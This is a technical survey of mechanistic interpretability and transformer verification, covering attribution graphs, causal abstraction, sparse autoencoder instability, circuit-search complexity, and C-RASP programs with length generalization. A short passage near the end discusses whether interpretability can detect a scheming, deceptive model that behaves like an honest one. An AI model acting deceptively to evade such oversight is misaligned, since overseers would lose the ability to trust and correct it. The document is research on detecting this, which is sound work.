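The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a replacement network whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, the researchers substitute these features for the MLPs and add a separate node for whatever error remains. They also hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. With these fixed, features affect one another linearly, so the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the size

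$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight along all the paths between them. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5 to the second feature's input. Software then removes nodes and edges that hardly influence the output, and a person groups and labels the rest.

For a prompt to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to the answer, "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement network, Lindsey's team then tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

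Lindsey's team reported that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure reflects how often the researchers felt they understood something, not a measured success rate. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The stand-in is also rough. In a smaller model that Ameisen's team studied, replacing the MLPs without correcting the errors left the most likely next token unchanged only about half the time.

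Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended where it did, which is most of the mechanism in the circuit that names "Anna". A graph may also no longer hold after a small change to its prompt. Ladner and Althoff searched for single-word synonym swaps that would disturb the features of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder. At the worst layer, the 20 strongest features before and after the swap had an overlap of 0.27, which means they shared eight or nine of the 20. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, because 21% of the single-word swaps also changed its next-token prediction.

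### Causal abstraction as a simulation relation

To show that a complicated program implements a simpler one, a computer scientist can look for a simulation relation. This is a pairing between the states of the two programs such that, if two states are paired and the complicated program takes a step, the simpler one can move to a state paired with the new one. Causal abstraction is the counterpart for neural networks, and it also requires the pairing to hold when someone intervenes during the run.

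Let $\tau$ map the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. There are then two ways to get from an activation $h$ to a later state of the algorithm. One can run the next part of the network, $N$, and translate the result, or translate first and run the next step of the algorithm, $A$. The two routes must agree:

$$\tau(N(h)) = A(\tau(h))$$

Under an intervention that sets some activations to $c$, the algorithm must respond in the same way when its corresponding variable $v$ takes the value $\tau(c)$:

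$$\tau\big(N(x;\, h \leftarrow c)\big) = A\big(x;\, v \leftarrow \tau(c)\big)$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes this concrete. A network sees four objects and must output

$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big)$$

so the answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does. One hypothesis is that the network first computes a variable $v$ for whether the left pair matches. Given the objects A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "false". Now take the activations that supposedly hold $v$ from a run on A, B, C, C, where the left pair doesn't match, and patch them into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched and answer "true".

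Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[N\big(x_i;\, h_v \leftarrow h_v(x'_i)\big) = A\big(x_i;\, v \leftarrow v(x'_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the input being run, $x'_i$ is the input that supplies the swapped value, and $h_v$ is the part of the activations that is supposed to hold $v$. A score of 1 on a random sample of swaps is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove a simulation relation, which has to hold for every state. IIA also measures only final answers, so it doesn't test whether every intermediate step matches.

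A variable rarely corresponds to its own separate set of neurons, so researchers usually apply an invertible map $\phi$ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into activations. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains $\phi$ by gradient descent so that the swaps produce the answers the hypothesis predicts. The original version restricts $\phi$ to rotations and reflections.

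### Four axioms and a transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, start from abstract interpretation instead. They split the network into components $N_1, N_2, \dots$ and the explanation into matching components $A_1, A_2, \dots$. An abstraction function $\alpha_i$ translates activations into the explanation's symbols, and a concretization function $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Each of these equations must then hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on inputs from a chosen distribution:

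| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = A_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = A_i(\alpha_{i-1}(N_{<i}(x)))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $N(x) = N_{>i}(\gamma_i(A_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $N(x) = N_{>i}(\gamma_i(A_i(\alpha_{i-1}(N_{<i}(x)))))$ |

Researchers test the equivalence axioms by comparing internal states, and the replaceability axioms by putting part of the explanation into the running network and checking that the output stays the same. Testing components separately isn't enough, because errors can build up. If each of 50 components is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input.

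Palumbo's team trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula such as $(x_0 \vee x_1) \wedge (x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$ true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

In the first block, attention at the second variable of each clause falls mostly on that clause's two variables, which suggests that the block parses the formula into clauses. In the second block, only 34 of the MLP's 512 neurons matter to the answer, and all of them make the answer "satisfiable" more likely. Each responds to formulas that are satisfied by particular assignments of true and false to the variables. The explanation is therefore that the network does a brute-force search, in which the 34 neurons together check the 32 possible assignments and the network answers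 "satisfiable" if any neuron is active.

The parsing explanation passed the equivalence test on all 80,000 test formulas when $x_0 \vee x_1$ and $x_1 \vee x_0$ counted as the same clause. When the order had to match, the error bound rose to 85%. Replacing the whole first block with the parser changed the final answer on about 4% of formulas.

For the 34 neurons, Palumbo's team compared two descriptions. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that satisfying some assignment makes a neuron less active. The figures are upper confidence bounds on the error rate:

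| Test at the 34 neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Description gets the neurons' states wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Substituting the description changes the answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the network's answer better. This can happen because the last step is roughly a logical "or", so a formula that activates three neurons gives the same answer as one that activates four. An analyst who compared only outputs, which is what IIA measures, would therefore choose the less accurate description of the neurons.

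The results also depend on the translation functions. In the substitution test, $\gamma$ sets active neurons to 2, although $\alpha$ counts anything above 0.5 as active. Without that amplification, substituting the decision trees changed up to 25% of answers. When Palumbo's team applied the axioms to Nanda's network for addition modulo 113, the explanation matched perfectly if states with the same effect on later steps counted as equal. When they rounded the middle component's values to one decimal place, the explanation never matched. A reported $\varepsilon$ is therefore hard to interpret without $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the rule for equality. The axioms concern a distribution of inputs, so passing them does not prove that the explanation holds for every formula.

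### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", and the question is which of these the network uses.

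The network was small enough for the team to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The team also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

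The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Nobody has shown how far these results apply to transformers trained on text, but Méloux's team argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

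We can detect the failure when a second search, run in a different order or from a different starting hypothesis, finds another explanation that scores equally well. Méloux's team found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. They suggest using stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including the parts left out of the circuit, and checking an explanation against several independent criteria. They also consider the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations if each one predicts and controls the behaviour. That is reasonable for some purposes, but two circuits that give the same results on normal inputs may predict different results when someone removes a head or changes the domain.

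### Maps that can fit almost anything

Causal abstraction has a further problem if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Sutter's team proved that, under five assumptions, one can then align any algorithm with any network that solves the same task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can therefore carry out the algorithm itself. It identifies the exact input from its activations, computes the algorithm's answer after a swap, and supplies an activation from which the network produces that answer.

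The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, but Sutter and colleagues often found one. They used the task from Wang's study and tested the hypothesis that the model stores the order in which the two names appear. With a non-linear $\phi$, they reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

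An untrained network that scores as well as a trained one is a clear warning sign. So is the sharp drop in IIA that Sutter's team found when they tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data. To catch these problems, researchers can test on new data, run the same analysis on random weights, and report how accuracy changes with the complexity of $\phi$. Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps also helps, and in the Pythia experiment the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's real ability. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, and some known features don't seem to be linear. Sutter's team offer no general rule for balancing accuracy against complexity.

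"Any algorithm" also overstates what happened in practice. One hypothesis for the four-object task was that the network copies the first object into a variable. Even the non-linear maps reached only about 50% IIA for this hypothesis, which is chance. Sutter's team attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they used, so a bigger map might have succeeded.

### Features that come from the text or the random seed

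In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same random-weights test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with randomized weights. Researchers typically score a feature's label by checking whether a language model given only the label can identify where the feature is active. The labels for the random models often scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, the team kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the score fell to near chance.

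A likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure. A random network still gives the word "serendipitous" similar activations wherever it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word, and "fires on 'serendipitous'" is an accurate label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models but not random ones, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the trained models were building more abstract concepts. They therefore recommend publishing a random baseline alongside label scores and measuring abstractness directly. Their result is about the scores, so it doesn't imply that trained models lack meaningful features.

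Another weakness is that retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same data can change many of its features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features across each pair to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. For an autoencoder with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. For one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

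Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Many of these were interpretable. One responded to articles and similar words in formal legal language, with a label score of 0.91 out of 1, but its closest match in another run was a much vaguer feature for punctuation and short connecting words. A single autoencoder therefore misses interpretable features, so the lack of a "deception" feature in one is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

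Longer training increased the overlap, while larger autoencoders reduced it. An older design, which penalizes the total activation instead of keeping a fixed number of features, was more consistent. Others have trained two autoencoders together to make their features agree. Paulo and Belrose would give up the idea of one true list and treat the features as one useful way of dividing up the activations. A proof can still use these features, provided the claim names the particular autoencoder and bounds its error on the domain.

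### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Some of these difficulties come from the search. GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ subsets of attention heads, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to try. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many natural versions of the problem are intractable even for plain multi-layer perceptrons, under standard complexity assumptions. Several are hard even to approximate.

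Researchers often remove one component at a time and leave it out if its removal does no harm. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network that shows how this can go wrong. It has two binary inputs, $a$ and $b$, and combines six components by XOR. The first component computes $b$, the second and third both compute $a$, the fourth and fifth both compute $a \oplus b$, and the last is always 0, so the network outputs $b$.

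The search removes the last component because it has no effect. Removing any one of the remaining five changes the output, so the search stops there, even though the first component is enough by itself. The other four cancel in pairs, so the search would have to remove both members of a pair at once to show that they are unnecessary.

Hadad and colleagues use the example to separate four meanings of "minimal":

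| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | First five components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | First three |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Second and fourth |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | First alone |

Adolfi's team suggest looking for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a weaker goal, and proved that binary search finds one easily. The full network passes the test and an empty one fails, so as components are added in a fixed order, one of them must turn failure into success. Repeatedly halving the range finds that component in about eight tests for 144 heads, whereas making sure that a circuit is locally minimal can take around 10,000. However, a quasi-minimal circuit can contain many unnecessary components, so researchers should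 state which kind of minimality their circuit has. Hadad's team also replace tests on sampled inputs with proofs over continuous regions of inputs.

### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this record. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares such understanding to having a proper debugger instead of a few print statements. He thinks it matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model acts just like one that isn't scheming. He also thinks claims that the programme has failed are exaggerated, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests of faithfulness.

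In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They want to start from a problem that matters for advanced AI safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. Earlier that year, Nanda's team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They accept curiosity-driven work, but want to see it help with such tasks before researchers build on it.

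Non-identifiability is a bigger problem for Gao's aim than for Nanda's, because a probe that catches harmful requests is useful whether or not it reflects the model's one true algorithm. But success on a stand-in task is weak evidence about cases the task doesn't contain, which are the cases that worry Gao. Nanda accepts that limit and has argued that interpretability will not reliably detect a deceptive model and should be one safeguard among several, whereas Gao hopes that a sufficiently complete explanation could settle whether a model is deceptive.

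## Describing a transformer's behaviour as a short program

A labelled circuit shows which components matter, but a person still has to work out what those components will do on untested inputs. A short program with the same behaviour would make this much easier. It would define the output exactly for every input, and computer scientists have tools for proving that two programs are equivalent. The hard part is finding a programming language that matches what transformers can do, and especially what they can learn.

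### RASP and C-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed the first such language, RASP, in 2021. Its main operations imitate an attention head. For each position in the input, one operation selects all the positions that meet a condition, and others average a value over the selected positions or count them. For example, selecting the positions with the same letter and counting them turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

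RASP is too permissive, because its programs can use positions in ways that trained transformers rarely learn. C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is limited to little more than counting. A program is a list of rules, and each rule has a value at every position of the string. Boolean rules, which are true or false, can test the current symbol, combine other Boolean rules with "and", "or" and "not", or compare two counts. Counting rules return whole numbers. The most important one, $\#(B)$, is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where the Boolean rule $B$ is true. Others add, subtract or choose between counts. The program accepts a string if its last rule is true at the last position.

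Four rules are enough to recognize balanced brackets:

```
L := #( [ )
R := #( ] )
V := L < R
D := (#(V) = 0) and (L = R)
```

$L$ and $R$ count the opening and closing brackets so far. $V$ is true wherever more brackets have closed than opened, and $D$ requires that this has never happened and that the two counts are equal. On the balanced string `[[]]`, the rules take these values:

| | `[` | `[` | `]` | `]` |
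|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| V | false | false | false | false |
| #(V) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | false | false | false | **true** |

The string `[]][` also has two brackets of each type, but the program rejects it because of the violation at the third position:

| | `[` | `]` | `]` | `[` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V | false | false | true | false |
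| #(V) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | false | true | false | **false** |

A transformer can run this program because a head that attends equally to every position computes an average. If the values are 1 where a rule is true and 0 elsewhere, the average is the count divided by the number of positions. For example, if a start marker precedes `[]][`, the network represents $L$ and $R$ after the third symbol as 1/4 and 2/4. An MLP can compare them because the denominators match. Counting the violations takes another layer because $V$ is the result of comparing counts.

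*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) shows that this correspondence is exact. Programs whose counts are nested $k$ deep recognize the same languages as transformers with $k$ layers, under a precision assumption discussed below. For every $k$, some problem can be solved at depth $k$ but not at depth $k-1$. In experiments, the theory closely predicted how many layers trained transformers needed for problems of this type. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a transformer can implement a program with a width of only two dimensions per subformula plus a constant.

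Gao's circuit for nested lists, learned in training, uses the same method, averaging over the preceding text. Its errors on long lists show where the theory overestimates what transformers can do, because the theory assumes exact arithmetic, in which a small fraction is as usable as a large one.

### What counting can't express

Many results use an extended version of C-RASP in which a rule can test the remainder when the position is divided by a fixed number, and a count can be restricted to a fixed-size window just before the current position. This version can express an induction head, because it can count how often one symbol has directly followed another.

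It still can't express parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is even, because the remainder test applies to positions, not counts. It also can't express the flip-flop language, which contains the strings of a, b and e where the last symbol other than e is b. This language is a simple model of memory, in which a and b write a value and e leaves it unchanged. The last write may be arbitrarily far back, so no fixed window is guaranteed to contain it, and counting over the whole string doesn't show which write came last.

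Quote closing can run into the same problem. If a language has only one type of quotation mark, a position is inside a string exactly when the number of marks so far is odd, so checking this means computing parity. Brackets are easier because the opening and closing symbols differ. A tokenizer can remove the difficulty by merging the opening mark with the bracket before it, as in `("`, so that opening and closing marks become different tokens.

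Copying an arbitrary string is impossible for another reason. Suppose Alice sees the first half of an input of length $2N$ and Bob sees the second. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that Alice can send Bob $C\log N$ bits, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$, and Bob can then work out everything a transformer of the relevant type computes on his half. But to copy $N$ random bits, Bob would need all $N$. With $C = 20$ and $N = 1{,}000$, he would need 1,000 bits and gets only about 200. Adding numbers of any length is at least as hard, because adding zero to a number means copying it.

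### From short inputs to long ones

Researchers had known for years that transformers trained on short inputs handle longer ones well on some tasks and badly on others, but they couldn't predict which. Model size doesn't seem to be the deciding factor. In a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit addition all failed at 20 digits.

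Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers succeed on longer inputs when the task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted but only partly formalized version of RASP. Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized learner. For each $n$, the learner chooses a transformer with room for $n$ tokens. The transformer must be correct on all inputs of up to $n/2$ tokens, and its complexity must be within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the precision, the sizes of the weights and a penalty for attention that depends on distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every $n$ above some $N_0$, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens.

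The proof works because the complexity limit leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, even though there are infinitely many transformers. Each wrong algorithm fails at some finite input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to reveal a failure in every wrong algorithm, only correct algorithms remain.

Huang's team then trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized on all 13 languages with programs and none of the other four, and the algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. A standard measure from circuit complexity predicted generalization much less accurately.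 It ranks addition as easier than majority, the task of finding the most common symbol, although transformers generalize only on majority.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, trained transformers on the same tasks. These are some of their accuracies in per cent:

| Task | C-RASP program? | Up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
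| Majority of two symbols | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Copying with repeated symbols | No | 100.0 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Parity | No | 85.1 | 62.3 | 54.2 |
| Flip-flop | No | 82.2 | 58.2 | 42.8 |
| Three interleaved majorities | Yes | 100.0 | 95.9 | 70.3 |
| Blocks of a, b, c, d, e in order | Yes | 97.4 | 71.5 | 53.6 |
| An even number of a's and nothing else | Yes | 69.4 | 54.6 | 53.2 |

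The most striking result came from the two copying tasks. Both models were perfect at the lengths they trained on, but only the model whose task has a C-RASP program stayed nearly perfect on longer strings.

The last three rows don't fit the prediction. The interleaved majorities are the clearest exception, because that model fit the training lengths perfectly. In the final row, the transformer never learned the task even at short lengths, so the theorem, which assumes a perfect fit, doesn't apply. Huang's team avoided most such cases by averaging over runs that were perfect on short inputs and choosing each architecture for its accuracy on lengths 51 to 100, so their results show what a well-chosen transformer can do rather than what a typical training run produces.

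The theorem about the idealized learner and the proofs that certain tasks have no program are settled, but it is still a conjecture that ordinary training generalizes on exactly the tasks with C-RASP programs. Nobody has shown that gradient descent finds the low-complexity solution, and the theorem doesn't rule out generalization on a task without a program. The theorem also covers only transformers with learned position vectors or no position information, whereas many current language models encode positions in other ways. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extended language, C\*-RASP, whose guarantee also rests on an idealized learner. Even so, the C-RASP theory is probably the best example so far of a theory that explains a failure people had already observed in transformers.

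### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem doesn't give the size of $N_0$. Suppose we know that a task has a C-RASP program of size at most $c$. A learner can identify the task from all strings of length up to $f(c)$, if $f(c)$ is large enough that any two inequivalent programs of that size differ on at least one of these strings. If we could compute such an $f(c)$, we could also decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to that length.

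In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can decide this, even for programs of depth two. They translate polynomial equations into programs that accept a string only if its letter counts solve the equations, so a program accepts some string exactly when its equations have a solution in whole numbers. The equation $x + y = z$, for example, becomes the comparison $\#(x) + \#(y) = \#(z)$. Multiplication is harder to translate. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have a whole-number solution. The required length $f(c)$ must therefore grow faster than any computable function.

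$f(c)$ depends on the hardest pair of programs of a given size, so this is less of a problem than it sounds. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues gives a polynomial bound for programs of depth one. Majority, for example, can be learned from strings whose length is quadratic in the largest constant the program may contain.

The result also depends on precision. C-RASP corresponds to transformers that keep a fixed number of bits outside attention, while the precision inside attention grows logarithmically with input length. If attention also has a fixed number of bits, a weight of $1/n$ eventually rounds to zero. Such a transformer can detect whether something has occurred earlier, but it can't keep an exact count. Yang and colleagues show that for these transformers a length exponential in the size of the program is enough and sometimes necessary. Under this more realistic assumption, majority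 is, strictly speaking, no longer expressible for strings of unlimited length.

An exponential length is still hard to reconcile with how quickly transformers generalize in experiments. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) narrows the gap by compressing repetition, so that a run of a thousand a's takes only a few symbols to write. The bound on the compressed length is polynomial, but the number of examples needed can still be exponential in the size of the smallest program.

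### Proving that two programs agree

Jiang and colleagues developed the first automatic method for checking C-RASP programs. They translate them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. The count of violations in the bracket program becomes two lines:

```
Nv = if V then 1 else 0;
Cv = (0 -> pre(Cv)) + Nv;
```

Here `pre(Cv)` is the value of `Cv` one step earlier, and `0 ->` supplies a zero at the first step, which has no earlier value. Lustre streams never end, so the translation follows each finite C-RASP string with an end marker and endless padding. To compare two programs, Jiang's team feed both the same stream and add a check that both have accepted the string or both have rejected it when the end marker arrives.

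Kind 2, a model checker built on SMT solvers, then tries to prove that no input can violate the check. It typically uses induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that one more symbol can't break it. For example, rewriting $L < R$ in the bracket program as $L + 1 \le R$ changes nothing for whole numbers, so both programs have identical counts after every symbol, and the proof covers strings of every length. Shortening the last rule to $L = R$ instead makes the check fail, and Kind 2 can return a counterexample such as `][`. Since equivalence is undecidable in general, Kind 2 will sometimes run out of time without an answer.

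### Learning a program from examples

Jiang's team also search for programs automatically with simulated annealing. Starting from some program with a fixed number of rules, the search repeatedly changes one rule and scores the result:

$$E(P) = 1000\,\mathrm{mis}(P) + 200\,\mathrm{unreach}(P) + 100\,\mathrm{size}(P)$$

The three terms are the number of examples the program gets wrong, a penalty for unused parts and the size of the program. The search always accepts a change that doesn't raise the score. It accepts a change that raises the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls over time, with occasional reheating, so that the search can escape from dead ends early on.

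With the published settings, however, the search almost never accepts a change that increases the score. The temperature starts at 1 and the smallest possible increase is 100, so the probability of accepting it is $e^{-100}$. Unless the implementation rescales the score, this is a greedy search that can also accept changes that leave the score the same.

The search becomes more reliable when Kind 2 checks its results. Given a reference program, the search proposes a smaller one, and Kind 2 either proves the two equivalent or returns a string on which they differ. That string joins the examples and the search resumes. In a second application, constrained learning, the program must fit a set of labelled examples and accept only strings that a partial specification also accepts. The table gives seconds of search and of checking, and a dash means that the method found no fully correct program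 within 300 seconds:

| Language | Accuracy on new examples, search alone | Smaller equivalent program: search / check | Constrained learning: search / check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 99.5% | 27.7 / 41.7 | — |
| a's, then b's | 100% | 7.7 / 46.8 | 10.2 / 8.9 |
| Equal blocks of a, b, c | 100% | 88.7 / 42.4 | — |
| Even number of a's only | 100% | 1.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 8.3 |
| Contains "ab" | 100% | 2.2 / 12.5 | 145.0 / 10.4 |
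| Majority | 100% | 4.8 / 19.9 | 61.4 / 8.9 |
| Contains a given letter | 92.5% | 2.2 / 12.5 | 48.0 / 13.6 |
| 2 letters in order (PT-2) | 100% | 9.2 / 29.7 | 133.7 / 12.0 |
| 3 letters in order (PT-3) | 100% | 91.3 / 46.4 | — |
| 12 letters in order (PT-12) | 100% | — | — |
| Brackets nested up to 2 deep | 100% | 63.9 / 90.8 | 68.5 / 48.2 |
| Brackets nested up to 3 deep | 98.0% | — | — |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 98.0% | — | — |
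| Tomita 1 (only a's) | 100% | 1.4 / 11.2 | 28.9 / 8.3 |
| Tomita 2 (repeated "ab") | 100% | 33.6 / 58.3 | 78.4 / 38.3 |
| Tomita 4 (no "aaa") | 100% | 50.2 / 52.0 | — |
| Tomita 7 (up to four alternating blocks) | 100% | 79.1 / 59.8 | 279.4 / 18.3 |
| Most frequent next symbol | 100% | 153.5 / 46.9 | 185.7 / 6.3 |

The method found a smaller equivalent program for 15 of the 18 languages and solved 11 of the constrained problems. On parity and three other languages that C-RASP can't express, the search alone never got more than about 83% of its training examples right. The bracket program in the first column is incorrect even though it gets 99.5% of new examples right, which shows why the proofs are useful.

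The value of a proof of equivalence depends on whether the reference program is correct. The technical report's appendix prints a program for "at least as many a's as b's" that accepts strings with at least as many b's as a's, and one for "contains an a" that checks for a b. Such mistakes are easy to make, and Kind 2 can't catch them because its input doesn't include the English description.

### From trained weights to a program

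Jiang's team call C-RASP an interpretable surrogate for transformers, but their search learns from labelled strings and does not use a transformer. A program learned this way describes the task, and it explains a trained network only if someone shows that the two agree. The transformer that copied short strings perfectly but never copied long ones correctly would match a correct copying program on every short example, yet the program would not explain why the network fails on long ones.

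One way to connect the two is to let the network label the examples. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did this in 2018 for recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. They used an algorithm called L\* to build a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. L\* needs answers to two kinds of question: whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be found by running it, and whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. They couldn't answer the second exactly, so they compared the automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states and refined one or the other whenever they disagreed. This found short strings that networks with perfect test accuracy got wrong, but ending without a disagreement doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network on every string.

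A recurrent network with fixed precision always has an exact automaton. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that if the network's memory holds $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each, the automaton has at most $2^{kD}$ states. Ten 16-bit numbers allow $2^{160}$ states, so the automaton is readable only if the network effectively uses a few of those states.

Michaud and colleagues (2024) used the network's internals more directly in a method called MIPS. They trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, converted the hidden states into bits or integers, and searched for simple formulas describing how these change from one step to the next. MIPS outputs these formulas as a Python program. MIPS solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write the program. The evidence that each program agrees with its network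 still came from tests.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted the transformer architecture during training so that they could convert the trained weights directly into a Python program. The program matches the model by construction, but the method doesn't work on a model already trained in the usual way. Jiang's team know of no similar restriction that would produce a C-RASP program.

### How hard it is to verify a transformer

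Transformers accept inputs of different lengths, which makes verifying them harder than verifying networks with a fixed number of inputs. How much harder depends on the type of attention and on the precision:

| Attention | Precision | Can an algorithm always decide whether two models accept the same strings? |
|---|---|---|
| Each head attends to one position (unique-hard) | Rational weights or a fixed number of bits | Yes, but the problem is EXPSPACE-complete |
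| Softmax | Fixed number of bits everywhere | Yes, by testing strings up to an exponential length |
| Softmax, two or more layers | Fixed outside attention, growing with input length inside | No |
| Equal weight on all top-scoring positions (average-hard) | Growing with input length | No |

EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input. To prove the first row, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that small transformers can enforce very long patterns. One example accepts only strings of the form `0000a#0001b#0010c#...`, in which 16 blocks are numbered in binary and only certain letters can be neighbours. With $N$ bits there are $2^N$ blocks, enough to describe the memory of a computer, and the transformer can check that each step of a long computation follows from the one before. The shortest string it accepts may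 then be around $2^{2^N}$ symbols long. For $N = 10$, that is about $10^{308}$ symbols, ignoring constants. A claim that such a model rejects every string would be false, but every string it accepts would be too long for anyone to type.

The same succinctness limits automaton extraction, because the smallest automaton equivalent to a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. The fixed-precision version of these results assumes that the hardware always adds numbers in the same order. A transformer that can write out an unlimited number of intermediate steps can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can verify such models in general.

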